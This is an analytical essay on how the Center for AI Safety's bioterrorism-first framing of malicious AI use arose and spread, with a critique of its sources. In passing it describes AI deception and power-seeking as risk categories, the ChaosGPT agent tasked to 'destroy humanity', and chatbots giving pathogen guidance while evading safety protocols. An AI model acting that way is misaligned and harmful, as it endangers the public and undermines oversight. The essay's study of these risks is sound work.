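# How the Center for AI Safety's bioterrorism-first account of malicious AI use spread

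## What is the bioterrorism-first framing?

The bioterrorism-first framing is a way of introducing the malicious use of artificial intelligence. It starts with biological attacks by terrorists or lone individuals, such as an engineered pandemic, and covers all other misuses later, including propaganda, surveillance and hacking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit directed by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a version of this framing in June 2023. Parts of that version have since appeared in other people's documents, sometimes sentence for sentence.

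In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside set out to bring together dangers that other authors had described separately, often for a narrow readership. They explain in a footnote that they mostly write for researchers who do experimental work on AI, but that this paper uses imagery, stories and a simplified style because it is for a wide audience. Those features also make a text easy to teach from and quote.

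Framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, which shapes how readers understand it. A frame can do this without any false statements. For example, *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, describes a "misuse frame" for AI and political violence, which treats AI as an instrument that violent groups or states use. Veilleux-Lepage finds this frame valuable but incomplete, because it leaves out how AI is affecting labor markets, institutional authority and people's relationships, and therefore the conditions that lead to political violence.

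The bioterrorism-first framing is a narrower frame within the malicious-use framing, in which a writer presents bioterrorism before other misuses of AI. This ordering is a mild form of selection, since nothing has to be left out. It becomes stronger when the stories, examples and proposed remedies follow the same order, as they mostly do in the 2023 overview.

### The four categories

In the overview, a catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to very large numbers of people. An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Hendrycks and colleagues count both extinction and a permanent dystopia as existential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

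*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* divides catastrophic risks by source and assigns each source a kind of cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Malicious use has an intentional cause, because somebody uses AI in order to do harm. The AI race has an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control even though this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI systems and the organizations that build them. Rogue AIs have an internal cause, the difficulty of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

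So the scheme sorts risks by cause, and the same kind of event can belong in any of the four categories. Biological disaster appears in all of them, but it comes first only under malicious use, where terrorists make a pathogen. Under the AI race, a military automates its bioweapons research and accepts a 10 percent chance of a leak because the alternative looks like losing a war. The section on organizational risks includes a real accident, the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility. In the section on rogue AIs, an uncontrolled system threatens humanity with a bioweapon it designed.

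The overview does not present its order as a ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their scenarios are likelier than others, and that some could not happen together, but they do not say that the likeliest or the worst come first. In the October 2023 revision, they expect that if an existential catastrophe comes, its likeliest source will be AI races that nobody managed to halt. The AI race is the second of the four categories, so the categories are not ordered by likelihood. They do call the growing power of malicious actors one of the most severe threats of the coming decades, but that judgment is about the whole category, and bioterrorism's position is not a judgment of its own likelihood or severity.

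### Inside the malicious use section

The section opens with an anecdote about a terrorist attack in Tokyo, then makes the general argument that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, and that recklessness can do as much damage as malice. The example, which comes before the subsection on biology, is a research team that releases an AI system with biological research capabilities, hoping to speed up science and save lives. The release also gives a tool to anyone who wants to develop a bioweapon.

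That subsection, "Bioterrorism", is the longest of the four. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will enable more people to make dangerous pathogens, that it could make the pathogens more harmful, and that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

"Unleashing AI Agents" comes next. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own in pursuit of an open-ended goal, and the worry is that someone will deliberately release one with a harmful goal. The example given is ChaosGPT, which appeared a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. An open-source project had turned the model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity." It looked up nuclear weapons, sent some tweets and got no further. Most of the subsection concerns why someone might release such an agent. Those who might do so include people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, psychopaths, and users so attached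 to their chatbots that they demand freedom for them. Workers who have lost their livelihoods to automation might also want revenge. This last motive is close to Veilleux-Lepage's point that AI may create grievances as well as arm the people who hold them, but it gets only one sentence.

"Persuasive AIs" covers large-scale personalized disinformation, some of it delivered by chatbots that people regard as friends. It also covers the danger that a few actors could control whatever the public still trusts. For instance, a government might run a "fact-checking" system that suppresses true reports of its own abuses.

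The last subsection, "Concentration of Power", builds on the other three. Governments alarmed by bioterrorism, rogue agents and disinformation might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI in a few trusted hands. This could lead to a totalitarian regime that AI makes very difficult to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, and add that corporations could entrench themselves similarly. The order of the section matters most here, because abuse by states enters the argument largely as an overreaction to terrorists. An author who started with surveillance could have used much the same material to present the fear of terrorism as a pretext for it.

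Biology also comes first in nearly every place a hurried reader would look. In the executive summary, bioterrorism is the first specific risk listed under malicious use, and better biosecurity is the first remedy. "Engineering biochemical weapons" heads the preview of the section. The section's only story is about bioterrorism. A biotechnology startup's AI model leaks, an extremist group that had failed for years because it lacked expertise uses it to design a virus, and millions of people die. The story is deliberately vague, to avoid inspiring anyone. The policy suggestions start with biosecurity, including access controls for AI systems with biological capabilities and the removal of such capabilities from general-purpose systems. Measures that would apply to any kind of misuse come afterward: restricted access, detection of unusual behavior and legal liability for developers. In the paper's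 conclusion, terrorists who create deadly pathogens are the only example of malicious use.

A shorter account on the Center for AI Safety's website keeps the four categories and lists new pandemics first under malicious use. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (print edition 2025) has "Bioterrorism" as the first subsection on malicious use in its opening chapter.

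Near the end of the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the bioterrorism-first order when they discuss existing problems that AI could make worse. They begin with unequal power, followed by manipulation and disinformation, and mention bioweapons only after those. They then name power concentration, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation as issues already causing harm, and leave out bioterrorism.

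### Where the hacking went

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under the AI race rather than malicious use, in a section titled "Cyberwarfare" within the part on military competition. Much as they do for pathogens, they argue that AI could lower the barrier to entry and make attacks more numerous and more destructive. But they say an attack that physically damages a power grid or a water system may need the skills of a state. If AI helps the attackers hide, the victim may retaliate against the wrong party, and a war may follow. Their example is the Russian military unit that broke into Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours.

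This placement under the AI race is reasonable for conflict between states, but it fits crime less well. In the overview's story about organizational risks, an inexperienced hacker uses a company's AI system to try to breach a large bank's network, which is malicious use. The overview also puts autonomous weapons under the AI race, although one illustration's caption there mentions drone swarms held by terrorist groups as well as militaries.

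This classification leaves biological and chemical weapons as the only weapons, in the ordinary sense of the word, in the malicious use section that could cause mass casualties. The other entries are released AI agents, which were still speculative in 2023, and propaganda and concentrated power, which do their damage slowly. Bioterrorism therefore has no similar threat to compete with for first place. Moving cyberattacks into the section would have added one with a record of real incidents.

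This arrangement does not seem to be fixed doctrine at CAIS. In a later interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks groups cyberattacks with bioweapons as the more extreme forms of malicious use, above disinformation. That makes the 2023 arrangement useful for tracing influence. Plenty of people worry about bioterrorism, but opening a discussion of misuse with it and placing hacking under a race between states are two choices that need not go together.

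### The Tokyo anecdote

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo left bags of liquid on Tokyo subway trains, and the vapor killed and injured commuters. The liquid was a nerve agent, so the attack was chemical. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the liquid without naming it, and they don't mention that the cult had also tried biological weapons.

The chapter's cited source, Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999), describes several attempts at biological terrorism in Japan between 1990 and 1995, none of which led to reported injuries. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025), a paper on a different group, puts the number of Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attempts at ten. The cult that introduces the chapter's case about bioterrorism killed people with chemical weapons after its biological attempts had failed. This can support the CAIS argument, because Olson mentions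 that the cult was rich but not very successful at recruiting biologists, and the extremists in the CAIS story lack expertise until they get hold of an AI model. It can equally suggest that biological weapons are hard to use even for people with money, laboratories and years to work. The anecdote as printed doesn't give readers enough information to weigh either interpretation.

The details also differ from Olson's. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's account, *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, matches CAIS's numbers more closely but not its description of them.

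| Account | Deaths | Injuries | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 13 | 5,800, all "seriously injured" | To bring about the end of the world |
| Olson | 12 | Just under 3,800, with nearly 1,000 in hospital | To kill police officers before they could raid the cult |
| Japan's Ministry of Justice | 13 | More than 5,800, a count of everyone who received victims' benefits | To prevent a raid |

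The word "seriously" is an error. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. The account of the motive is at best simplified. Olson describes a doctrine full of Armageddon, but insists that the objective that day was not irrational, because the cult knew the police were coming.

### Telling a copy from a likeness

Small faults like these can help show whether a later author drew on CAIS. The best evidence is sentences copied from the CAIS text with little or no change. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reprints sentences from the bioterrorism subsection and keeps the reference numbers, which match the CAIS paper's bibliography.

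Acknowledged borrowing means that a document names CAIS as the source of its categories, its order or its examples. It shows that the author knew the CAIS text. Verbatim reuse alone may not show this, because the author could have copied the sentences from another document. Citing the overview only for the claim that AI could be dangerous does not mean the author adopted its order.

Even without copied sentences or a citation, a shared example is some evidence of borrowing if it comes with the same wording or the same error. Editors of old manuscripts have long reasoned this way, because two scribes can get a correct reading from many places but seldom make the same odd mistake independently. If two texts share only an order or an example, a common source or a common interest would explain the likeness just as well.

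Suppose a policy briefing opens its section on AI misuse with the Tokyo attack. If it gives 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries without a source, that isn't evidence that it copied the CAIS paper, because the same figures are available from the Ministry of Justice. If it says 5,800 people were *seriously* injured, again without a source, copying is likely, though a careless writer might add the adjective independently. If it cites Olson for 13 deaths and 5,800 serious injuries, that is nearly conclusive evidence of copying, because Olson gives neither number and the CAIS paper has the same mismatch between text and footnote. A figure of 14 deaths would suggest a different source, since Japan Today carried a report that another victim, who had suffered severe brain damage in the attack, died in 2020.

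The apocalyptic motive is weaker evidence than the adjective, because many writers describe the cult in those terms. Jonas Sandbrink also opens an article about ChatGPT and bioterrorism with Aum Shinrikyo, and describes the group as aiming for the collapse of civilization. But he describes a different scene, in which three trucks spray a yellow liquid at sites in and around Tokyo in the summer of 1990, and the passage shares no figure or distinctive phrase with the CAIS anecdote. Judging by that opening alone, the resemblance is what one would expect if two people writing about AI and biological attacks independently thought of the same cult.

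## Where did the order come from, and who else was using it?

A year before the overview, two of its three authors published a list of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" of AI that began with weaponization and contained almost nothing about biology. The list appeared in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which they wrote for machine learning researchers who wanted to work out how their projects affected existential risk. They posted the paper in June 2022 under their university affiliations rather than CAIS's name.

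Their examples of weaponization are mostly about states. They mention AI systems that outperform humans at aerial combat, new chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks and military leaders who have discussed letting AI control nuclear silos. They also worry that an accident in an automated retaliation system could start a major war. They then turn to rogue actors, where they bring up biological weapons as a comparison. They argue that one malevolent person is enough to cause massive harm with AI, as with nuclear and biological weapons. Elsewhere in the paper, they say AI could help detect new biological hazards by scanning hospitals.

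Hendrycks and Mazeika don't explain their order, but they call weaponization a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks, which would be a reason to discuss it early.

The paper's appendix contains a mistake that could help trace later copies. It credits the discovery of new chemical weapons to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The study it cites, by Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), used a different program built for drug discovery, as the paper's main text correctly says. The 2023 overview also distinguishes the two programs. An author who repeats the AlphaFold claim therefore probably got it from the appendix or from something based on it.

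### The website list and the May 2023 statement

CAIS was still using the 2022 hazards in the spring of 2023. In April, Business Insider's *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios* (2023) went through all eight under a CAIS graphic. At the end of May, the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed four scenarios from the CAIS website. Weaponization came first in both articles, but neither mentioned biological weapons. The BBC's example was drug-discovery tools that could be used to build chemical weapons, and Business Insider's were cyberattacks and nuclear silos.

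The website evidently took its wording from the 2022 paper. The BBC quoted it as saying that misinformation could "undermine collective decision-making" and also quoted the phrase "pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship". Both phrases are in the paper's appendix. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, an undated repost that credits CAIS, lists the eight hazards in a slightly different order, with misinformation second and enfeeblement fourth. If the repost is accurate, CAIS rearranged the list at some point but kept weaponization first. The repost's one-line description of weaponization doesn't mention biology either.

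On May 30, 2023, CAIS published its best-known sentence, which mentions pandemics as a comparison, not as something AI might cause. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the one-sentence statement, which described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison is about how seriously governments should take AI, so someone could sign the statement while believing that AI will never help anybody make a pathogen.

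The statement doesn't divide AI risk into types, so the bioterrorism-first order can't have come from it. It did lead a lot of news coverage to mention AI and pandemics together shortly before the overview came out. This may have made it easier for readers to accept AI as a cause of pandemics, but that is a guess.

### What changed in June 2023

In the overview, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside broke up the old list and distributed its contents among the four new categories.

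| Hazard in 2022 | Meaning | Where most of it went in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People use AI for destruction | AI race (states' weapons) and malicious use ("Bioterrorism") |
| Enfeeblement | People hand over so much to machines that they can't govern themselves | AI race |
| Eroded epistemics | Misinformation and persuasive AI make people less rational | Malicious use ("Persuasive AIs") |
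| Proxy misspecification | An AI system pursues a flawed stand-in for what people want | Rogue AIs |
| Value lock-in | One group's values become permanent | Malicious use ("Concentration of Power") |
| Emergent functionality | Abilities or goals appear that nobody planned | Organizational risks (abilities) and rogue AIs (goals) |
| Deception | An AI system misleads people because this helps it reach a goal | Rogue AIs |
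| Power-seeking | An AI system gathers power because power is useful for most goals | Rogue AIs |

The three hazards from the 2022 list that went into malicious use are still in the same order: weapons, persuasion, then entrenched power. Only the subsection on deliberately released AI agents has no hazard of its own in that list. So bioterrorism may come first simply because it took weaponization's place. This would fit with the overview, which doesn't claim that the order is a ranking.

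Inheritance explains the position better than it explains the choice of biology. Weaponization had covered fighter aircraft, cyberattacks, nuclear command and chemical weapons, and any of these could have opened the new section. Hendrycks and colleagues moved the military examples to the discussion of the AI race. That left the passage about rogue actors, which already used biological and nuclear weapons as its two models for a technology that one person could use to kill on a huge scale. Nuclear weapons are much harder for a private group to obtain than biological ones. A pathogen is also a better example of catastrophe than a chemical weapon because it can spread from person to person.

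New reading must have played a part too. In the bioterrorism subsection, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt three times, including for their estimate of how many people could already make new pathogens. They also cite a 2023 report on tabletop DNA synthesis machines and a 2023 study of chatbots and dual-use biology. The 2022 weaponization entry uses none of these sources. The main evidence kept from that entry is the drug-discovery experiment, which concerned chemicals. It appeared next to aerial combat in 2022 and under the heading "Bioterrorism" in 2023.

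The emphasis also shifted from an arms race between countries to terrorism. The 2022 discussion of weaponization starts with countries that may find it hard not to build powerful AI weapons, since the country with the most intelligent systems could have a strategic advantage. In the 2023 subsection, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some states still run bioweapons programs but suggest that the greater risk may come from groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and ISIS, or from disturbed individuals.

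### Where the four causes came from

The overview's four kinds of cause come from its reference 4, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a 2016 workshop paper that had been online since November 2015. Yampolskiy listed four ways an AI system might become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. He divided each by whether it happened before or after deployment, which made eight pathways.

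Hendrycks and colleagues kept Yampolskiy's four headings but changed much of what was under them. Yampolskiy's environmental causes are oddities, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware or an AI program extracted from an alien radio signal. They don't include companies or countries racing each other. His category of mistakes includes goals misaligned with human values, which the overview puts under rogue AIs. His independent pathway mainly covers systems that improve themselves until they escape their original rules. A later author who pairs "environmental" with competitive pressure is therefore following CAIS's version.

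Intent comes first in both schemes. Yampolskiy argues that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because someone who wants to build a dangerous system can include every other kind of flaw in it. CAIS could have taken the idea of opening with malicious use from him, or it could have kept the order of the earlier list, which already put weaponization first.

The bioterrorism example, however, did not come from Yampolskiy, whose examples of purposeful danger are robot soldiers, drones, cyber weapons, computer viruses, automated crime and hackers who corrupt a safe system. He also imagines activists who free an AI system from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free, a motive similar to one in the overview's subsection on releasing AI agents.

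### Who else was worried about biology?

Other lists of AI risks included biological misuse before June 2023, but they didn't usually put it first. In March of that year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* listed twelve risks that the company had examined before releasing the model. The proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons was fifth, after hallucinations, harmful content, social bias and disinformation. In August 2022, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts to test the model, and their fields included biorisk and chemistry. In a footnote, OpenAI says the list of risks isn't meant as an ideal hierarchy, but acknowledges that this disclaimer doesn't stop a list from favoring some perspectives over others. The same caution applies to the CAIS list, which has no such disclaimer.

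In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its table of capabilities begins with cyber-offense and lists weapons acquisition, which covers both access to existing weapons and help with building new ones, after deception and persuasion. These two documents are good evidence that AI developers and researchers were thinking about weapons without prompting from the overview, but not that putting biology first was an established habit.

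Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a better example of someone who emphasized bioterrorism independently. On July 25, 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he singled out medium-term risks such as this one for their "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He considered short-term risks such as bias less severe and long-term risks to humanity further off.

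The overview can't have prompted Anthropic's study of biological misuse, which began earlier. Fox News quoted Amodei as telling the senators that Anthropic had spent "the last six months" studying such misuse with biosecurity experts, so the work began in about January 2023, some five months before the overview appeared. He could still have taken his emphasis from CAIS, since he had signed its statement in May and testified about a month after the overview. But he sorted risks by when they might arrive rather than by cause, and he based his warning on Anthropic's own work, which looked at steps in making a bioweapon that people can't learn from Google or textbooks.

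Both Anthropic and CAIS could draw on an older concern with engineered pandemics in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century, his highest figure for any specific hazard except AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited that book in 2022 when they defined existential risk. John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson had argued in 2020 that AI could lower some of the barriers to designing dangerous pathogens, a central claim of the CAIS subsection three years later. People who had read this literature already knew, before the CAIS overview appeared, that combining AI and biology might be dangerous.

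Other orders also appeared in the literature. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin bases his categories on a 2019 survey of experts and judges war to be the biggest threat. He singles out bioweapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying weapons in the near term, but varies which he names first, so their order evidently doesn't matter to him. The paper's several mentions of "CAIS" aren't evidence of the Center's influence, because they refer to "comprehensive AI services", an unrelated idea about how advanced AI might be organized.

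At least one taxonomy from the same month as the overview, June 2023, put weaponization last. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes this taxonomy, which sorts risks by who is accountable for them. The first of its six types is diffusion of responsibility, and the last two are criminal weaponization and state weaponization. The taxonomy opens with a reference to CAIS's May statement, so people who knew about CAIS and shared its fears evidently didn't always start with terrorists.

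### The 80,000 Hours profile

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* is an example of how hard it can be to tell whether one text influenced another or only resembles it. 80,000 Hours is a career advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Its profile is undated but cites results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025, so its writers had about two years in which they could have read the overview.

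The profile and the overview look very similar at first sight. The profile's discussion of weapons begins with bioweapons. Like the overview, it argues both that natural pandemics have been among the deadliest events in history and that engineered ones could be deadlier and more infectious. Both texts argue that AI could lower the barriers for attackers, and both cite the drug-discovery experiment by Urbina and colleagues. Both recommend legal liability for developers, limits on access and better biosecurity. They also share a slightly unusual term, "biochemical weapons", which CAIS uses in the preview of its malicious use section and 80,000 Hours in a note.

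The term is weak evidence because it appears in the abstract of the drug-discovery study. The abstract also contains "computational proof", a phrase that 80,000 Hours uses to describe the experiment but the overview does not. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how many molecules the program generated and how quickly, and 80,000 Hours mentions neither. Whoever wrote the note was most likely looking at the study itself, which would explain both the similarity between the two descriptions and the phrase that CAIS could not have supplied.

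The rest of the profile's notes cite O'Brien and Nelson, another 2020 paper by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a June 2023 paper in which Jonas Sandbrink separates the biological risks of chatbots from those of specialized design tools. The main text cites Ord. Neither the text nor the notes mention CAIS. An author working from these sources could easily have written a section that begins with bioweapons.

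80,000 Hours and the overview also disagree on substance. 80,000 Hours says bioweapons are the new weapons that concern it most, so its order is a ranking, unlike the overview's. It puts cyberweapons next, whereas the overview covers cyberattacks under the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the danger from terrorists and lone individuals. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and powerful governments are more likely than these to get hold of AI systems capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, and it puts arms races between countries ahead of terrorism when it explains how the weapons could lead to catastrophe.

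The profile cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools. The survey question gave "engineered viruses" as its example, which suggests how common the example had become. The profile adds in a note that more of the researchers were concerned about false information (86 percent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent), so 80,000 Hours would not have put bioweapons first if it had ordered its misuses by how many researchers worried about them.

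CAIS may still have influenced the profile. People at 80,000 Hours have surely read CAIS's work, and a writer can take an order from one text and then look up the evidence in others. But the profile has no Tokyo anecdote, no set of four causes and no sentence that matches the overview's, and there are other explanations for its order and for the study that both texts cite. The profile does rely on CAIS research in one place, without naming the organization. It cites the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence of what AI models can do, and Hendrycks coauthored the paper that introduced the test. But 80,000 Hours could have cited the test wherever in the profile it put bioweapons, so the citation doesn't show that the order came from CAIS.

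## Do the sources support the argument about bioterrorism?

Most factual claims in the bioterrorism subsection of the 2023 overview have citations, many to works by specialists. But several of these works support a narrower claim than the sentence that cites them, and the sentence that makes a forecast from these facts has no citation.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Plagues have caused some of the worst disasters in history, and an engineered pathogen could be deadlier or spread more easily than a natural one.
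2. Biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people can make pathogens. About 30,000 already can.
3. AI will add to their number by giving non-experts the knowledge they lack, and it could also help people design worse weapons.
4. Attackers have the advantage, because a disease can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defense.
5. The chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one. If AI multiplies that number by orders of magnitude, it multiplies the risk by orders of magnitude too.

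An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "orders of magnitude" implies at least a hundredfold increase. That conclusion rests mostly on the claim about proportion.

### Does the risk rise in proportion?

Let N be the number of capable people, a the share of them who attempt an attack in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is N × a × s, which rises in proportion to N only if a and s stay the same as N grows. The claim therefore assumes that people who gain the ability through AI are as likely to try to cause a pandemic, and as likely to succeed, as the people who already had the ability.

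Suppose AI raises N from 30,000 to 3 million. If the newcomers are a tenth as likely to try as the original 30,000 and a tenth as likely to succeed, the hundredfold increase in people only doubles the expected number of attacks. If they are just as likely to succeed but ten times as likely to try, the expected number rises almost a thousandfold. These figures are invented, but nothing in the overview rules out either case.

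A doctorate in virology takes years, and people who complete one usually have a career to lose. Someone who got the same ability from a chatbot in a few weeks wouldn't have gone through that selection, so the share of people with bad intentions could be higher among newcomers than among trained virologists. But the most determined people may not need AI. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the source of the 30,000 figure, Esvelt (2022) expects that a modern equivalent of the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial civilization, would probably train in virology. If he's right, AI would mostly add people who wouldn't have made the effort to train.

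Esvelt thinks intent varies between groups. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations, fewer than 10 rogue states, more than 1,000 extremists and more than 1,000 "zealots" who might be interested in pandemic agents. He uses "extremists" to mean people who want such a weapon to coerce others, and they can be deterred to some extent. Only the zealots want to use it, and he thinks most of them couldn't do original research. His account supports the overview's emphasis on terrorists and individuals, because he sees almost no military value in a weapon that spreads slowly and can't be aimed.

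The claim about proportion also assumes that a lack of skill and access is what stops a would-be attacker from causing a pandemic. Esvelt argues that the obstacle in 2022 was that nobody knew of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic if released. Until someone identified one, he thought, this kind of misuse "cannot yet occur". In earlier written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) asked how many actors had credible pandemic-class weapons and answered, "As far as we know, zero."

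Esvelt feared a sudden jump, in which researchers publish the genome of one suitable virus and thousands of people can make it at once. In his account, the skilled people already exist but lack a piece of knowledge, and without it even a hundred times as many of them still couldn't make the virus. An AI system that supplied the knowledge would therefore raise the risk far more than one that taught laboratory skills to beginners. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that future systems could produce knowledge that isn't available anywhere on the internet, but their forecast is about the number of people with skills.

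A smaller mathematical problem is that a probability can't go above 100 percent, even though the expected number of attacks can keep growing. If 30,000 people created a 1 percent chance of a pandemic each year, a hundred times as many equally dangerous people would create a chance of about 63 percent, and adding more people would raise it by less each time. This hardly matters for very small risks.

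The claim is defensible as a rule of thumb, since if you know nothing about the newcomers, it is reasonable to start by assuming that they resemble the existing group. But it is too crude to support the conclusion that risk increases a hundredfold, and the authors state the rule as a fact.

### Who can already make a pathogen?

According to the overview, an estimated 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology "to create new pathogens". But Esvelt's figure is for people with doctorates who could follow the simplest published instructions for assembling a virus whose genome scientists have already sequenced, which is much easier than inventing a new one.

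Esvelt reached the figure of 30,000 by a rough calculation. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. He assumed that at least three times as many scientists in more common fields also work with viruses, bringing the total to 10,000. He then assumed that the country trains about a third of all such scientists, which makes 30,000 worldwide. Each multiplier could easily be off by a factor of two. Esvelt wrote "perhaps 30,000", but the overview omits the "perhaps". In his summary, he used the more cautious figure of more than 1,000 people who could assemble a virus once someone had identified it as dangerous.

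He has better support for the general trend. He cites evidence that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year. Undergraduates and people with moderate skills can do so after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. So the number of people with the means was growing before chatbots existed.

The overview's figure for how fast the price of DNA falls is roughly right for 2002 to 2007. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the cost of gene synthesis (making DNA to order) halves about every 15 months. They cite Robert Carlson's *The changing economics of DNA synthesis* (2009), which was 14 years old when the overview appeared. Carlson has tracked these prices since 2000 and published the whole table in *dna synthesis cost data* (2022). Between 2002 and 2007, the price of a synthetic gene fell from $8 to 50 cents per base (one letter of genetic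 code), halving every 15 months. Between 2003 and 2017, it fell from $4 to 2 cents, halving about every 22 months.

That difference compounds, so if the price had halved every 15 months, DNA would have become more than 2,000 times cheaper over those 14 years. It became 200 times cheaper. The price also fell unevenly, taking more than three and a half years to halve from 2009 to 2014 and then dropping quickly.

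Carlson warns that these are prices, which companies have often set below their costs, and that they may not keep falling. In his update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), he says that prices for one newer method are hard to determine because the figures people give him differ by a factor of 100.

Even an accurate price trend wouldn't show how many people can make a pathogen, because cheaper DNA removes only one of the obstacles. The overview cites the price right after saying that the figure of 30,000 "could rapidly expand", as though the price supported that claim.

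### What had AI done by 2023?

The overview's main evidence that AI could help design worse weapons is a computer experiment on chemicals by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. A Swiss conference had invited the team, who worked at a drug discovery company, to speak about how people might misuse their technology. Their program normally proposed molecules that might work as medicines and penalized any that it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, they had it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those.

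Hendrycks and colleagues get the numbers right, and "candidate chemical warfare agents" is a fair description. Their claim that the program generated the molecules "entirely on its own" isn't quite true, because Urbina's team had decided what to reward, what sort of compound to aim for and what score was high enough. The molecules' toxicity was only a prediction, and the overview leaves out that nobody made any of them or checked whether anyone could.

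Hendrycks and colleagues make a bigger leap a few sentences later, when they say that similar methods could be used to create bioweapons. A pathogen has to survive, infect people and spread between them, and a program that predicts toxicity doesn't predict whether it can do any of these things. Urbina's team thought their approach would work for some larger molecules, but they didn't try it on viruses or bacteria.

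Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubted that the result mattered much even for chemistry, calling the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adding that the world already has enough of them. The Tokyo subway attack supports this, since Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades, and a shortage of designs didn't limit the number of deaths.

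The overview's claim about chatbots comes from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The groups used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and several other systems. The data were the reports each group gave at the end of the hour.

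The chatbots suggested four pathogens and explained in general terms how scientists obtain them. They also pointed the students to published laboratory instructions. Soice and colleagues found this alarming and concluded that such systems would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified any.

In their paper, they also acknowledge that this was "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, and they could use search engines on their own devices. No group worked without chatbots, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools such as a search engine.

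Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems like ChatGPT can provide step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest known pathogens "while evading safety protocols". The exercise gives some support to the claim about safety protocols. The claim about instructions goes further than Soice and colleagues did, because the detailed instructions were in scientific papers that the chatbots linked to, and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through one. Soice and colleagues thought the published instructions were so detailed that there was little need for this. If so, the danger came largely from the papers, which anyone could already find. Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots couldn't yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. The overview names two diseases as examples, one of which they considered out of reach for non-scientists.

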